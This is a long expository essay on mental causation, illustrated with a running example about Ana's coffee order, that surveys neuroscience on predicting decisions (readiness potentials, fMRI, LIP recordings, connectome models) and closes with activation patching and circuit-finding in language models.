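If all four realisers lead to coffee, the sum is 1. Anyone who knows that Ana has the intention can then predict her order perfectly, and learning which realiser she has would not improve the prediction. No single realiser is the difference-maker, because on a morning with $r_1$ she would still have ordered coffee if $r_2$ had occurred instead.

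Each single realiser also predicts her orders less well than the intention does. Suppose Ana has the intention on half of all mornings and always orders tea on the rest. On the 80% of mornings when $r_1$ is absent, she still orders coffee more than a third of the time ($0.3/0.8 = 0.375$), because one of the other three realisers is often present.

Now suppose that $r_4$ leads to tea. Perhaps it is a weak pattern of activity that fades while Ana stands in the queue. The probability of coffee given the intention becomes $0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9$, so the intention still predicts coffee well. Then Ana starts going to a different café, where she is usually tired and $r_4$ has a frequency of 0.7. The probability of coffee given the intention falls to 0.3. Each realiser leads to the same drink as before, but a forecaster who keeps predicting coffee will be wrong on seven mornings out of ten. Somebody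 who could tell the realisers apart would be right every time in both cafés.

The intention may still have caused her order on a particular morning. Suppose she has $r_1$ on Monday, and that $r_2$ and $r_3$ are close alternatives while $r_4$ is remote. Both conditionals are then true of her intention, and the relation is realisation-insensitive, because List and Menzies require the action to survive only some small changes of realiser. So her intention can have caused Monday's order even though her intentions don't reliably predict what she orders at the new café.

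List and Menzies mention a condition that would protect the forecast when they restate the exclusion argument in terms of probability. Once we know that the intention is present, knowing its realiser must not change the probability of the action:

$$\Pr(\text{coffee} \mid M \land r_i) = \Pr(\text{coffee} \mid M).$$

If this holds for every realiser, their frequencies can change without affecting the forecast. The condition fails in the second version of the example, where the probability of coffee is 0 given $r_4$ and 1 given any of the others. A forecaster who has seen only the overall figure of 0.9 cannot tell whether the condition holds. The figure would also be 0.9 if every realiser led to coffee nine times out of ten, and then the new café would make no difference.

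### Total cholesterol

An experimenter who tries to change the higher-level state faces a related problem. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers do not know that total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. The table gives the probability of heart disease in two versions of the story.

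| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, we can't predict the effect of setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The risk would be 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the total does not determine the levels of HDL and LDL, which are what affect the risk.

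Observing patients would not reveal the problem. In their imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. That puts 12% of the population in the safer medium group and 32% in the more dangerous one, so the rate of heart disease among people with a medium total is

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.1 + 0.32 \times 0.8}{0.12 + 0.32} \approx 0.61.$$

We can reliably use this figure to predict the health of the next person from the same population who has a medium total. But it would badly mislead a doctor who plans to bring patients to a medium total with a drug that raises HDL. Even a randomised trial of that drug, which would find a risk of 0.1, would not reveal that another drug could produce the same total with a risk of 0.8.

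In the second version, the total can be medium in the same two ways, but the risk of heart disease is 0.3 in both, so the effect of a medium total on heart disease is determinate however the doctor sets it. But the total is not a good variable for every purpose. A different disease in the example depends on HDL alone, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of a medium total on that disease is still ambiguous.

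Ana's intention is like the total. If $r_4$ leads to tea, then "give Ana the intention to have coffee" is an ambiguous instruction. An advertisement that always produced $r_4$ would give her the intention every time, but she would never order coffee. Even if all four realisers lead to coffee, they may do so at different speeds. Her intention would then have a determinate effect on what she orders but an ambiguous effect on how quickly she orders it. Neural network researchers test for this kind of mismatch with a method called causal abstraction.

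### What does better than the exact brain state

List and Menzies compare an intention with the precise brain state that realises it. The intention is less specific than the brain state, and the flask example suggests that this difference matters, rather than the difference between mental and neural. Boiling and molecular motion are both physical, and boiling is a better candidate for the cause only because it is less detailed.

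A neural description can leave out detail too. Suppose that the total firing of a certain group of neurons rises above a threshold in all four of Ana's realisers, and at no other time. This kind of activity, $N$, is a neural type that doesn't specify which of the cells fire. If all four realisers lead to coffee, $N$ satisfies the same two conditionals as the intention, because no close world contains one without the other. The condition of realisation-insensitivity then fails for $N$, and both the intention and $N$ are difference-making causes of the order.

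When $r_4$ leads to tea, a neural type can even predict behaviour better than the intention does. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ share some feature that $r_4$ lacks, that feature predicts coffee perfectly in both cafés. A psychologist could respond by dividing the intention into a firm kind and a faint kind, and the two descriptions would again predict equally well.

Whether brains contain such coarse types is an empirical question. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues for mental-level explanation with an example about taxi rides. One driver takes him to Victoria Station, and the next day another takes him to King's Cross. Both drivers understand where he wants to go and intend to take him there, but it would be extremely hard to state in purely physical terms what the two events have in common. The example gives some reason to doubt that a single neural type will cover different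 people and destinations. It gives less reason to doubt that one will cover a single person's coffee orders, which are closer to what neuroscientists try to predict. List also denies that the brain activity Benjamin Libet recorded before voluntary movements was a difference-making cause, partly because people could still cancel the movement.

The test also gives no reason to prefer mental tokens to neural types. "If Ana had not had the intention" means "if she had been in no state of that type". Suppose we ask instead about the particular event in her at 9:02, which happened to be realised by $r_1$. If an event with a different realiser would have been a different event, then she could have lacked this one, had another intention of the same type, and still ordered coffee. The particular event then fails the negative conditional, just as the exact brain state does. If we allow that the same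 event could have had a slightly different realiser, it may pass. But if the intention and the burst of firing are one event, as Davidson held, then the burst passes too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that builds on this last point by treating causes as tropes, which are particular instances of properties. According to the theory, Ana's instance of intending and her instance of being in a certain neural state are the same trope, so neither can exclude the other as a cause. Critics reply that Honderich's objection to Davidson also arises for tropes.

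### Causation as production

Defenders of Kim can accept the facts of the flask example but deny that it concerns causation. They can say that certain water molecules struck the glass and broke it, and that "the water was boiling" summarises what such molecules were doing. In the same way, particular neurons set off the muscles of Ana's mouth. If causes must produce their effects, a conditional about what would have happened without the intention describes a pattern that neurons produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the complaint that mere dependence of this kind is "causation lite". Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit propose, as a compromise, that physical properties are causally efficacious and higher-level properties are causally relevant in a weaker, explanatory sense.

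List and Menzies reply that scientists find causes by controlled experiments and statistical comparisons, which show what depends on what. On their view, such evidence is direct evidence of causes, whereas anyone who thinks causation is production must go beyond it and infer some hidden force. This is a good reason to think that psychologists and neuroscientists investigate difference-making. It does not show that production is unreal, and it will not satisfy a reader who thinks that freedom requires one's intentions to produce one's actions. A forecaster, or anyone who wants to change what Ana orders, can ignore the dispute, because both sides expect the same results from the same interventions.

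### Dependence on the comparison

Suppose the pigeon's trainer has only two triangles, one crimson and one blue. If the triangle had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked, so crimson passes the test, as red does. If the trainer also has a scarlet triangle, crimson may fail, even though the pigeon and its peck are the same. Likewise, Ana's exact brain state makes a difference to her action when compared with a state in which she intends to have tea, but not when compared with another realiser of the intention to have coffee.

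The natural reply is to state the comparison in the causal claim. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri note that interventionists already treat causal claims as contrastive. "She ordered coffee because her brain was in $r_1$ rather than $r_2$" is false, "She ordered coffee because her brain was in $r_1$ rather than in a tea-intending state" is true, and these verdicts don't conflict. But on this view we can no longer speak of the one level at which the cause of an action lies.

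We also need to specify the effect carefully. Some philosophers think that mental and physical properties are relevant to different effects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a belief may explain why somebody hailed a cab at all, while its physical realiser explains the exact movement of the arm. Similarly, Ana's precise brain state may better explain why she spoke at a certain pitch, even though it was too specific to explain why she asked for coffee.

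Such flexibility is fine in explanations, because people want to know different things, but it is more of a problem for a theory of what causes are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson would let our interests decide what counts as a good explanation but not which events cause which. This is one more reason to read proportionality as a test of explanations, as Marras and Yli-Vakkuri do.

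### Which worlds are closest

The negative conditional for Ana's exact brain state is false only if she still orders coffee in some of the closest worlds without that state. This is plausible when she has firmly made up her mind. But physical detail may matter most when a person is wavering. If the smallest change in Ana's brain would have made her order tea, then she orders tea in the closest worlds where her brain state is different, and her exact state was a difference-maker.

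We could avoid this by stipulating that a world where Ana keeps her intention is always closer than one where she loses it. But then we would nearly be assuming what List and Menzies want to show, because the exact brain state would fail the test in almost every case.

They answer that this is an empirical question, settled by testing whether people perform an action when they have a given mental state and refrain when they do not. Such experiments can support the two conditionals for the intention. They provide less evidence about realisation-insensitivity, because testing that would require changing the realiser while keeping the intention in place. List's later claim, that intentions vary together with actions more robustly than the intentions' precise realisers do, is easier to check because researchers can measure this over many occasions without ranking possible worlds. But the measured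 correlation depends on how often each realiser occurred on those occasions, which is why the forecast of 0.9 went wrong in the new café.

### Whether mental states need to cause anything

*Mental causation is not load-bearing*, published in 2026 on the blog Unstable Ontology, argues that the debate matters less than it seems to. It begins with the problems that mental causation is supposed to solve. If conscious experience has no physical effects, it is hard to see why it evolved, why people's reports of their experiences match those experiences, or why physical and mental states go together as they do.

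The blogger proposes that we can answer these questions without mental causes if we have intelligible supervenience, which means that once we understand the physical and the mental facts, we can see why the first imply the second. For example, a computer's hardware can run a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and anyone who knows how the hardware works can see why its state fixes the state of the virtual machine. In the video game Minecraft, monsters called creepers blow up buildings. A physicalist can insist that only the hardware causes anything and still explain why a building vanishes when a creeper explodes, because we can see how the state of the hardware includes both.

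The blogger also argues that mental causation without intelligible supervenience does not explain why our reports match our experiences. Some philosophers think that the basic particles of physics have an inner nature made of experience, which would mean that experiences have physical effects. But it still seems conceivable that somebody could be physically just like us and have no experience of colour, and that person would still report seeing red.

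Unstable Ontology is about how we know about consciousness, and its argument is strongest there. The argument also adds something about decisions that the two conditionals leave out. If we understood why each of $r_1$ to $r_4$ amounts to an intention to have coffee, we might also see that $r_4$ is a faint one and anticipate trouble in the new café. We could not anticipate it from a list of past correlations alone.

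But we can know why a brain state amounts to an intention without knowing what the intention leads to. To learn that, we need to know what Ana would do with and without the intention, either from an experiment or by working it out from a detailed enough understanding of her brain. The blogger allows for this, and suggests that causation may be missing from fundamental physics but still be useful in science and everyday life. List and Menzies need little more than that, since their conditionals describe what depends on what and imply nothing about hidden forces.

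## What brain activity predicts about decisions

How well a recurring kind of brain activity predicts a choice depends on the kind of choice. The best-known experiments study choices that people have no reason to make one way rather than another, such as when to move a finger. Benjamin Libet and colleagues started this work in 1983. Their participants flexed a finger or wrist whenever they liked, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). *Looking for the right intention* describes how the participants also watched a rotating clock hand and reported where it had been when they formed the intention to move.

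When the researchers averaged many recordings, they saw the voltage drift slowly downwards before the movement. This drift, called the readiness potential, began hundreds of milliseconds before the reported intention. Libet took it as a sign that the brain had already decided unconsciously. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues explain in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019) that, on this interpretation, the drift leads inevitably to the movement once it has begun. If so, anyone who saw it begin could predict the movement with confidence.

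Averages of this kind can't support such a forecast, because researchers make them by starting from each movement and looking backwards. They show how often a drift precedes a movement, whereas a forecaster needs to know how often a movement follows a drift. Suppose we divide a recording into short windows, one in ten of which ends in a movement. A drift occurs in 90% of the windows that end in a movement and in 30% of the others. Then

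$$\Pr(\text{movement} \mid \text{drift}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 0.25.$$

The drift would precede nearly every movement, yet a forecaster who relied on it would be wrong three times out of four.

### Left or right

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues tried to predict whether people would press a left or a right button. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, participants chose freely between the buttons while a series of letters appeared on a screen, and later reported which letter they had seen when they decided. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how the researchers then trained a computer program on brain patterns from some of the choices and tested it on others.

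The program predicted the button correctly 55–60% of the time, up to seven seconds before people said they had decided, according to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*. The earliest information came from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) calls this region a candidate for the unconscious origin of such choices.

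The lead time is impressive but the accuracy is low, since guessing would be right half the time. A choice between two equally likely buttons carries one bit of information. If a prediction is right 60% of the time for either button, it supplies

$$1 + 0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.03 \text{ bits},$$

or about 3% of what a perfect prediction would supply.

*Free will debates* points out that the early activity may be a firm decision that the scanner measures badly, or a slight leaning towards one hand, which people often reverse before they press. We can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone. Better scanners could predict the button almost every time only if the activity were a firm decision.

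### The readiness potential as accumulated noise

Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the readiness potential is mostly accumulated noise. In their model a quantity $x$ changes a little at each moment:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + (I - kx_t)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi_t\sqrt{\Delta t}.$$

Here $I$ is a steady push towards movement, $k$ is the rate at which $x$ leaks away, and $c$ sets the size of the random fluctuations $\xi_t$. The person moves when $x$ reaches a threshold. Because $x$ changes gradually, it is usually fairly high shortly before it reaches the threshold. If we line up many movements and average $x$ over the time before them, we get a smooth build-up, even though nothing had been decided when it began.

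*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that, on this account, the decision comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. This is close to when people say they became aware of the decision. A high value of $x$ still makes a movement more likely soon, but $x$ can also drift back down. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) later studied the model with fluctuations that are correlated over time, as they are in real nervous systems.

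In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, researchers recorded activity across the cortex of mice that could pull a lever for water whenever they liked. They could predict a pull three to five seconds ahead, and their predictions were more accurate with all the cortical areas than with any single one. They concluded that the activity has structure that random fluctuations lack, so noise may not be the whole explanation. But in some mice the pattern that preceded a pull changed over time, so anyone using it to predict pulls might have to keep relearning it.

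### Choices with consequences

Maoz and colleagues asked whether the readiness potential also precedes choices that people care about. Participants first rated 50 charitable causes. Then they saw two at a time and pressed a key for the left or the right one. In deliberate trials, the key press decided which of the two organisations would get $1,000. In arbitrary trials, each got $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Both kinds of trial used the same kind of display and required the same movements. The researchers analysed recordings from 18 participants.

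The readiness potential appeared clearly before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones. In the last second before the key press, the voltage sloped significantly downwards in 14 of the 18 people when they chose arbitrarily, and in 5 of them when they chose deliberately. The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices (1.6 seconds) with their slower arbitrary ones (1.4 seconds). They made this comparison because deliberate choices took longer overall, 2.3 seconds on average against 1.0, which might have explained the difference.

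The evidence that the potential differs is stronger than the evidence that it is absent before deliberate choices. The main analysis was inconclusive about absence, but when the researchers measured the voltage relative to its level just before the final half-second, the data favoured absence by about three to one.

Another signal, the lateralised readiness potential, was the same before both kinds of choice. It reflects preparation in the motor cortex to move a particular hand. It starts much later, after the person has selected an action, so it gives a forecaster little warning.

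Maoz and colleagues explain their results by extending Schurger's model. Each option has its own $x$, and the first $x$ to reach a threshold of 0.3 determines the choice. Without noise, $x$ would settle at $I/k$. In easy deliberate choices, the fitted level is about 0.44 for the cause the person had rated higher and 0.12 for the other, so only the preferred cause would reach the threshold. In the matching arbitrary choices, the levels are about 0.45 and 0.40, both above the threshold, and the noise is almost three times as large. Noise therefore has much more influence on which key the person presses. The model also assumes that deliberate choices depend on a different brain region from the one where the readiness potential arises, but the experiment did not test this directly.

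The ratings predicted deliberate choices far better than the brain signals in these experiments predicted button presses. In deliberate trials, people chose the cause they had rated higher 91% of the time, or 99% when the two ratings were far apart and 83% when they were close. In arbitrary trials they did so 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. A general fact about someone's mind, that they prefer one cause to another, therefore predicted their choice well only when the choice had consequences.

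Maoz and colleagues think that activity in circuits that represent value probably precedes deliberate choices. But they argue that a signal found before arbitrary choices may be missing before other choices, so researchers have to test each signal on the kind of decision they want to predict. This testing matters even more for decisions like choosing a career or a partner, which can take months as people gather information and change their minds. Participants in this experiment chose between two names on a screen in a couple of seconds.

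### Ramps and steps

An average can also misdescribe the individual decisions it summarises. Researchers have trained monkeys to watch a cloud of moving dots and report its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. On average, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire faster and faster as the monkey approaches a decision for the target those neurons respond to. Many neuroscientists took this rise to show that the brain gradually accumulates evidence up to a threshold, as in the models above.

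Latimer and colleagues argued in 2015 that on a single trial the firing rate might jump instead. Suppose a neuron's rate jumps from $r_0$ to $r_1$ at a random moment, equally likely to be any time between 0 and $T$. By time $t$, the jump has happened on a fraction $t/T$ of trials, so the average rate is

$$\bar r(t) = r_0 + (r_1 - r_0)\frac{t}{T}.$$

A neuron's firing rate, averaged over many trials, can rise in a straight line even if the neuron never fires at an intermediate rate, because it may jump from one rate to another at a different time on each trial. Latimer and colleagues fitted ramping and stepping models to recordings of single neurons and found that the stepping model fitted about three-quarters of the choice-selective neurons better.

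The difference matters to someone who wants to predict a particular decision. If the firing rates jump, half the decisions are already settled halfway through the ramp. With a perfect reading of the rates at that point, we would predict those decisions correctly and guess the rest, so we would be right 75% of the time overall. With gradual accumulation we might also be right 75% of the time, but each forecast would be somewhat uncertain. The two accounts can therefore imply the same average firing rate and the same overall accuracy, but differ in how far we should trust the forecast on a given trial.

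Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) replied in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"* that the conclusion that neurons' firing rates jump in discrete steps depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. They also argued that the stepping model explained existing data less well than the accumulation model did.

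Recordings from single neurons were a poor way to settle the matter, because one neuron fires too irregularly to track its underlying rate during a single decision. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare this to working out how a flock of birds turns by watching one bird. Recording from many similar neurons at once was difficult because, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains, LIP neurons that respond to the same place in the visual field are scattered.

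In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used newer probes to record from many LIP neurons at once. On single trials, the population's activity drifted and fluctuated as an accumulation model predicts. The journal's editors called the evidence convincing. The finding strongly supports gradual accumulation in the population, though some individual neurons might still behave differently.

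The population can also represent a decision when single neurons can't. *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference* (So and Shadlen, 2022) reports recordings from monkeys that moved their eyes partway through a decision. The eye movement disrupted the signal in each neuron, but the active neurons passed information about the decision to others that became active afterwards. Someone predicting the choice from only the first group would have lost the signal while the decision was still going on.

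How the monkey must report its decision also matters. In the September 2026 preprint *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, So, Zylberberg and Shadlen describe monkeys that first signalled that they had decided, by looking at a neutral target, and only later signalled what they had decided. The researchers conclude that these demands organise the decision into distinct but coordinated patterns in LIP. If so, a pattern identified while monkeys report their choice with a single eye movement may not be enough to predict the choice when they report it in another way.

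### One rhythm, many circuits

Even when two animals behave the same way, their neurons may produce the behaviour differently. A well-studied case is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit in 2004 with many combinations of settings. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* reports that similar rhythms can come from vastly different membrane and synapse properties.

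In later simulations, reported in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, all the circuits in one group produced the same sequence of bursts with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed.

Marder told the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2018) that in real crustaceans, too, many parameters important to the circuit differ between animals by a factor of two to six. Crabs with different parameters all keep up the rhythm through large changes in temperature or acidity. But extreme changes make it break down, revealing differences between animals that are not apparent in the normal rhythm. So we can predict how a healthy crab's circuit will behave in ordinary conditions without knowing its particular parameters, but we need them to predict when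 it will fail.

In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the neural computations behind decisions vary between rats, similar to the variety behind a stomach rhythm. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of clicks, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, a rat had to turn towards the side with more clicks and ignore pitch. In others, it had to ignore location and turn right if more of the clicks were high and left if more were low. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats that did the task well.

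To do the task, a rat needs each click to affect its choice more when the feature it carries is relevant. Pagan and colleagues write the effect of a click as a product $s \cdot u$. Here $u$ is the push that the click gives to the neurons' activity, and $s$ describes how the network turns such a push into lasting evidence for one side. If a subscript 1 marks the relevant context and 0 the irrelevant one, simple algebra gives

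$$s_1 \cdot u_1 - s_0 \cdot u_0 = \bar s \cdot \Delta u + \bar u \cdot \Delta s,$$

where bars are averages over the two contexts and $\Delta$ is the relevant value minus the irrelevant one. A brain can make the left side positive by changing the incoming signal ($\Delta u$) or by changing how the deciding region handles it ($\Delta s$). With plain numbers, changing $u$ from 0 to 1 while $s$ stays at 1 has the same final effect as changing $s$ from 0 to 1 while $u$ stays at 1.

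Context can change the incoming signal in two ways. One moves the activity directly along the line that represents the accumulated evidence, so context has an immediate effect. The other moves the activity at right angles to that line and affects the evidence only as the network settles. A change in $s$ also affects the evidence gradually, as the network settles. A brain can use any one of these three solutions or a mix of them.

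The researchers built artificial networks that used different mixtures of these solutions. The networks' averaged activity looked much the same, and much like the rats', so the researchers could not use it to tell the solutions apart. They could, however, distinguish fast solutions from slow ones by the response to individual clicks. By this measure the rats differed widely, and a rat's solution for location did not predict its solution for pitch.

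The theory also predicts that if context takes time to affect the evidence, a click just before the choice should have nearly the same effect whether or not it is relevant, whereas if context acts at once, it should influence the effect of late clicks as much as that of early ones. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural response with clicks from the first half of each trial and the behaviour with clicks from the second half. Across both features in the seven rats, the two measures had a correlation of $r = -0.73$, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other ($0.73^2 \approx 0.53$). The theory predicts a negative correlation because a slow rise in the neurons' response after a click corresponds to a fall in the behavioural effect of later clicks.

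Predicting how much a late click will sway a trained rat requires knowing which solution the rat uses, but predicting how often it will answer correctly does not. The average rat would be a poor guide to the effect of a late click, because that is where the rats differ most.

### Predicting behaviour from a wiring diagram

Fruit flies offer a more direct test, because researchers have mapped the neurons of the adult fly's brain and the synapses between them. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) uses this map, called a connectome, to simulate about 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its input and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and the predicted chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The researchers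 left only one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse, and took the rest from the connectome and earlier studies.

Researchers then used the simulation to predict which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When they activated sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the relevant motor neuron fired every time. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the actual connections.

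In one experiment, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. Their simulation had predicted that activating 11 of the types would make the flies extend the proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. So 101 of the 106 predictions (95%) were correct. But since only 14 types had any effect, always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. The positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct. Across all 164 predictions that could be tested, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

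Some of the simulation's correct predictions were not obvious from the wiring. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna has 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming, and another group has 103. The simulation predicted that only the second group would activate that neuron strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons seem to hold back the first group's effect.

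The simulation gets some results wrong. No simulated neuron fires until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect, but activating one such neuron, called Phantom, in a living fly makes the proboscis extend, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. The simulation also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which may act through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. The model also ignores the fly's internal state, although flies extend the proboscis to sugar when they are hungry.

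*A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, June 2026) maps the circuits that connect touch-sensitive bristles on the fly's head to the brain. These circuits are arranged according to the bristles' positions, which helps explain how a fly aims its grooming at the spot that was touched.

### What the wiring leaves open

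A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how quickly each neuron responds or how strong each kind of synapse is. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate these properties by assuming that the circuit's function is to detect motion. They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types from the fly's visual system and trained the 734 unknown parameters, without recordings of neural activity, until the network could detect motion in videos.

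The researchers trained 50 such networks and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light or to darkness. They also predicted which neurons first respond to a particular direction of motion. Networks with the same wiring but random parameters predicted the preference for light or dark well, but did badly on direction. Predicting direction therefore required training on the task as well as the wiring.

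Even the wiring and the task together did not always determine how a neuron responded. One type of neuron, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 networks fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The upward group, which matches real flies, detected motion best, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.30 against 5.32 and 5.36 for the other two. The light and dark preferences of two neurons that feed into T4c were reversed between the upward and downward groups, so a researcher could infer them by measuring T4c.

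In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. The wiring often did not determine how a network that performs a given task behaves over time. According to a summary on the seminar site World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory helps researchers choose which neurons to record.

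Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also makes neurons' activity easier to predict. In simulated networks that recognise handwritten digits, they predicted each neuron's activity from the wiring and the task. Their predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only at 0.38 when 80% did. When they added an estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 in both cases. Most possible connections in real brains don't exist, which is encouraging for this approach.

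### When neural types predict

High accuracy means little unless we know how often a forecaster would be right without any measurement. The table compares the two rates for four of the predictions above.

| Prediction | Basis | Correct | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right button, seconds ahead (Soon and colleagues) | Brain scan | 55–60% | 50% |
| Which cause gets $1,000 (Maoz and colleagues) | Earlier ratings | 91% | 50% |
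| Which key, when both causes get $500 (Maoz and colleagues) | Earlier ratings | 52% | 50% |
| Whether activating a type of neuron extends the proboscis (Shiu and colleagues) | Wiring diagram | 95% | 87% |

The fly predictions had an advantage over the human ones because the researchers triggered the neural activity themselves. They did not have to ask whether it merely tended to precede the behaviour, as researchers must with a readiness potential. They could also find the same types of neuron in other flies, so they could use a map of one brain for experiments on many. They asked only whether the proboscis extended, because they did not expect the simulation to get exact firing rates right.

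Researchers are beginning to test models of the mammalian cortex in similar ways. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares artificial networks by how well they predict the effects of using light to alter neural activity in mice. Some biological constraints, such as a realistic arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions.

Prediction was harder when the description left out relevant differences. Whether a fly is hungry, which solution a rat has learned and whether a person cares about the outcome can all change what follows from the same general kind of activity. Once someone has discovered that a missing variable matters, researchers can sometimes add it, as Pagan and colleagues did when they measured each rat's response to single clicks.

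If Ana cares what she drinks, her order is more like choosing which charity gets $1,000 than like freely choosing a button. Asking her the day before whether she prefers coffee or tea would probably predict her order better than any of the human brain recordings described here. A recording might be most useful on mornings when she likes both about equally. Even when choosing between charities, people went against their own ratings in 17% of the hard choices.

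## How circuits are found, for a whole task and for a single prompt

Most methods for finding circuits use or approximate activation patching, in which researchers copy a piece of activity from one run of a network into another and see whether the output changes.

### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the experiment as three runs of the same network. These are the runs for the Mary and John prompt.

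1. In the clean run, the network processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they change the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John".
3. In the patched run, they give the network the corrupted prompt again but replace the output of one attention head with the output they saved from the clean run. The rest of the network carries on from there as usual.

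Let $D$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The effect of the patch is the share of the original difference that it restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose $D$ is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. The effect is $2.1/7 = 0.3$. The odds in favour of "John" fall from 33 to one in the corrupted run to about four to one in the patched run. The researchers then repeat the patched run for every other head. Zhang and Nanda averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts.

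*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same formula to models that count the letters in a word, and keeps only pairs of prompts whose clean and corrupted scores differ by more than 0.5. With a smaller difference, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio would mean little.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that detects that the sentence is in English does the same thing in both runs, so swapping its output changes nothing, even if the network can't answer without it. The result depends on which prompts are compared, just as it depended on the comparison in the example of the pigeon and the crimson triangle.

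Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Mary", and putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. These tests can pick out different heads. If a later head needs signals from both heads A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A works, but corrupting A does no harm because the signal from B remains.

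### The circuit that chooses Mary

Wang and colleagues found their circuit in 2022 with a more selective technique called path patching, in which the swapped activation reaches only one chosen part of the network. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that directly change the logits of the two names, then for the heads that influence those heads, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven classes. In the table, a head "attends to" a word when it takes information from that word's position.

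| Class of heads | What they do on the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal by another route, with the help of the information at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, pick up these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
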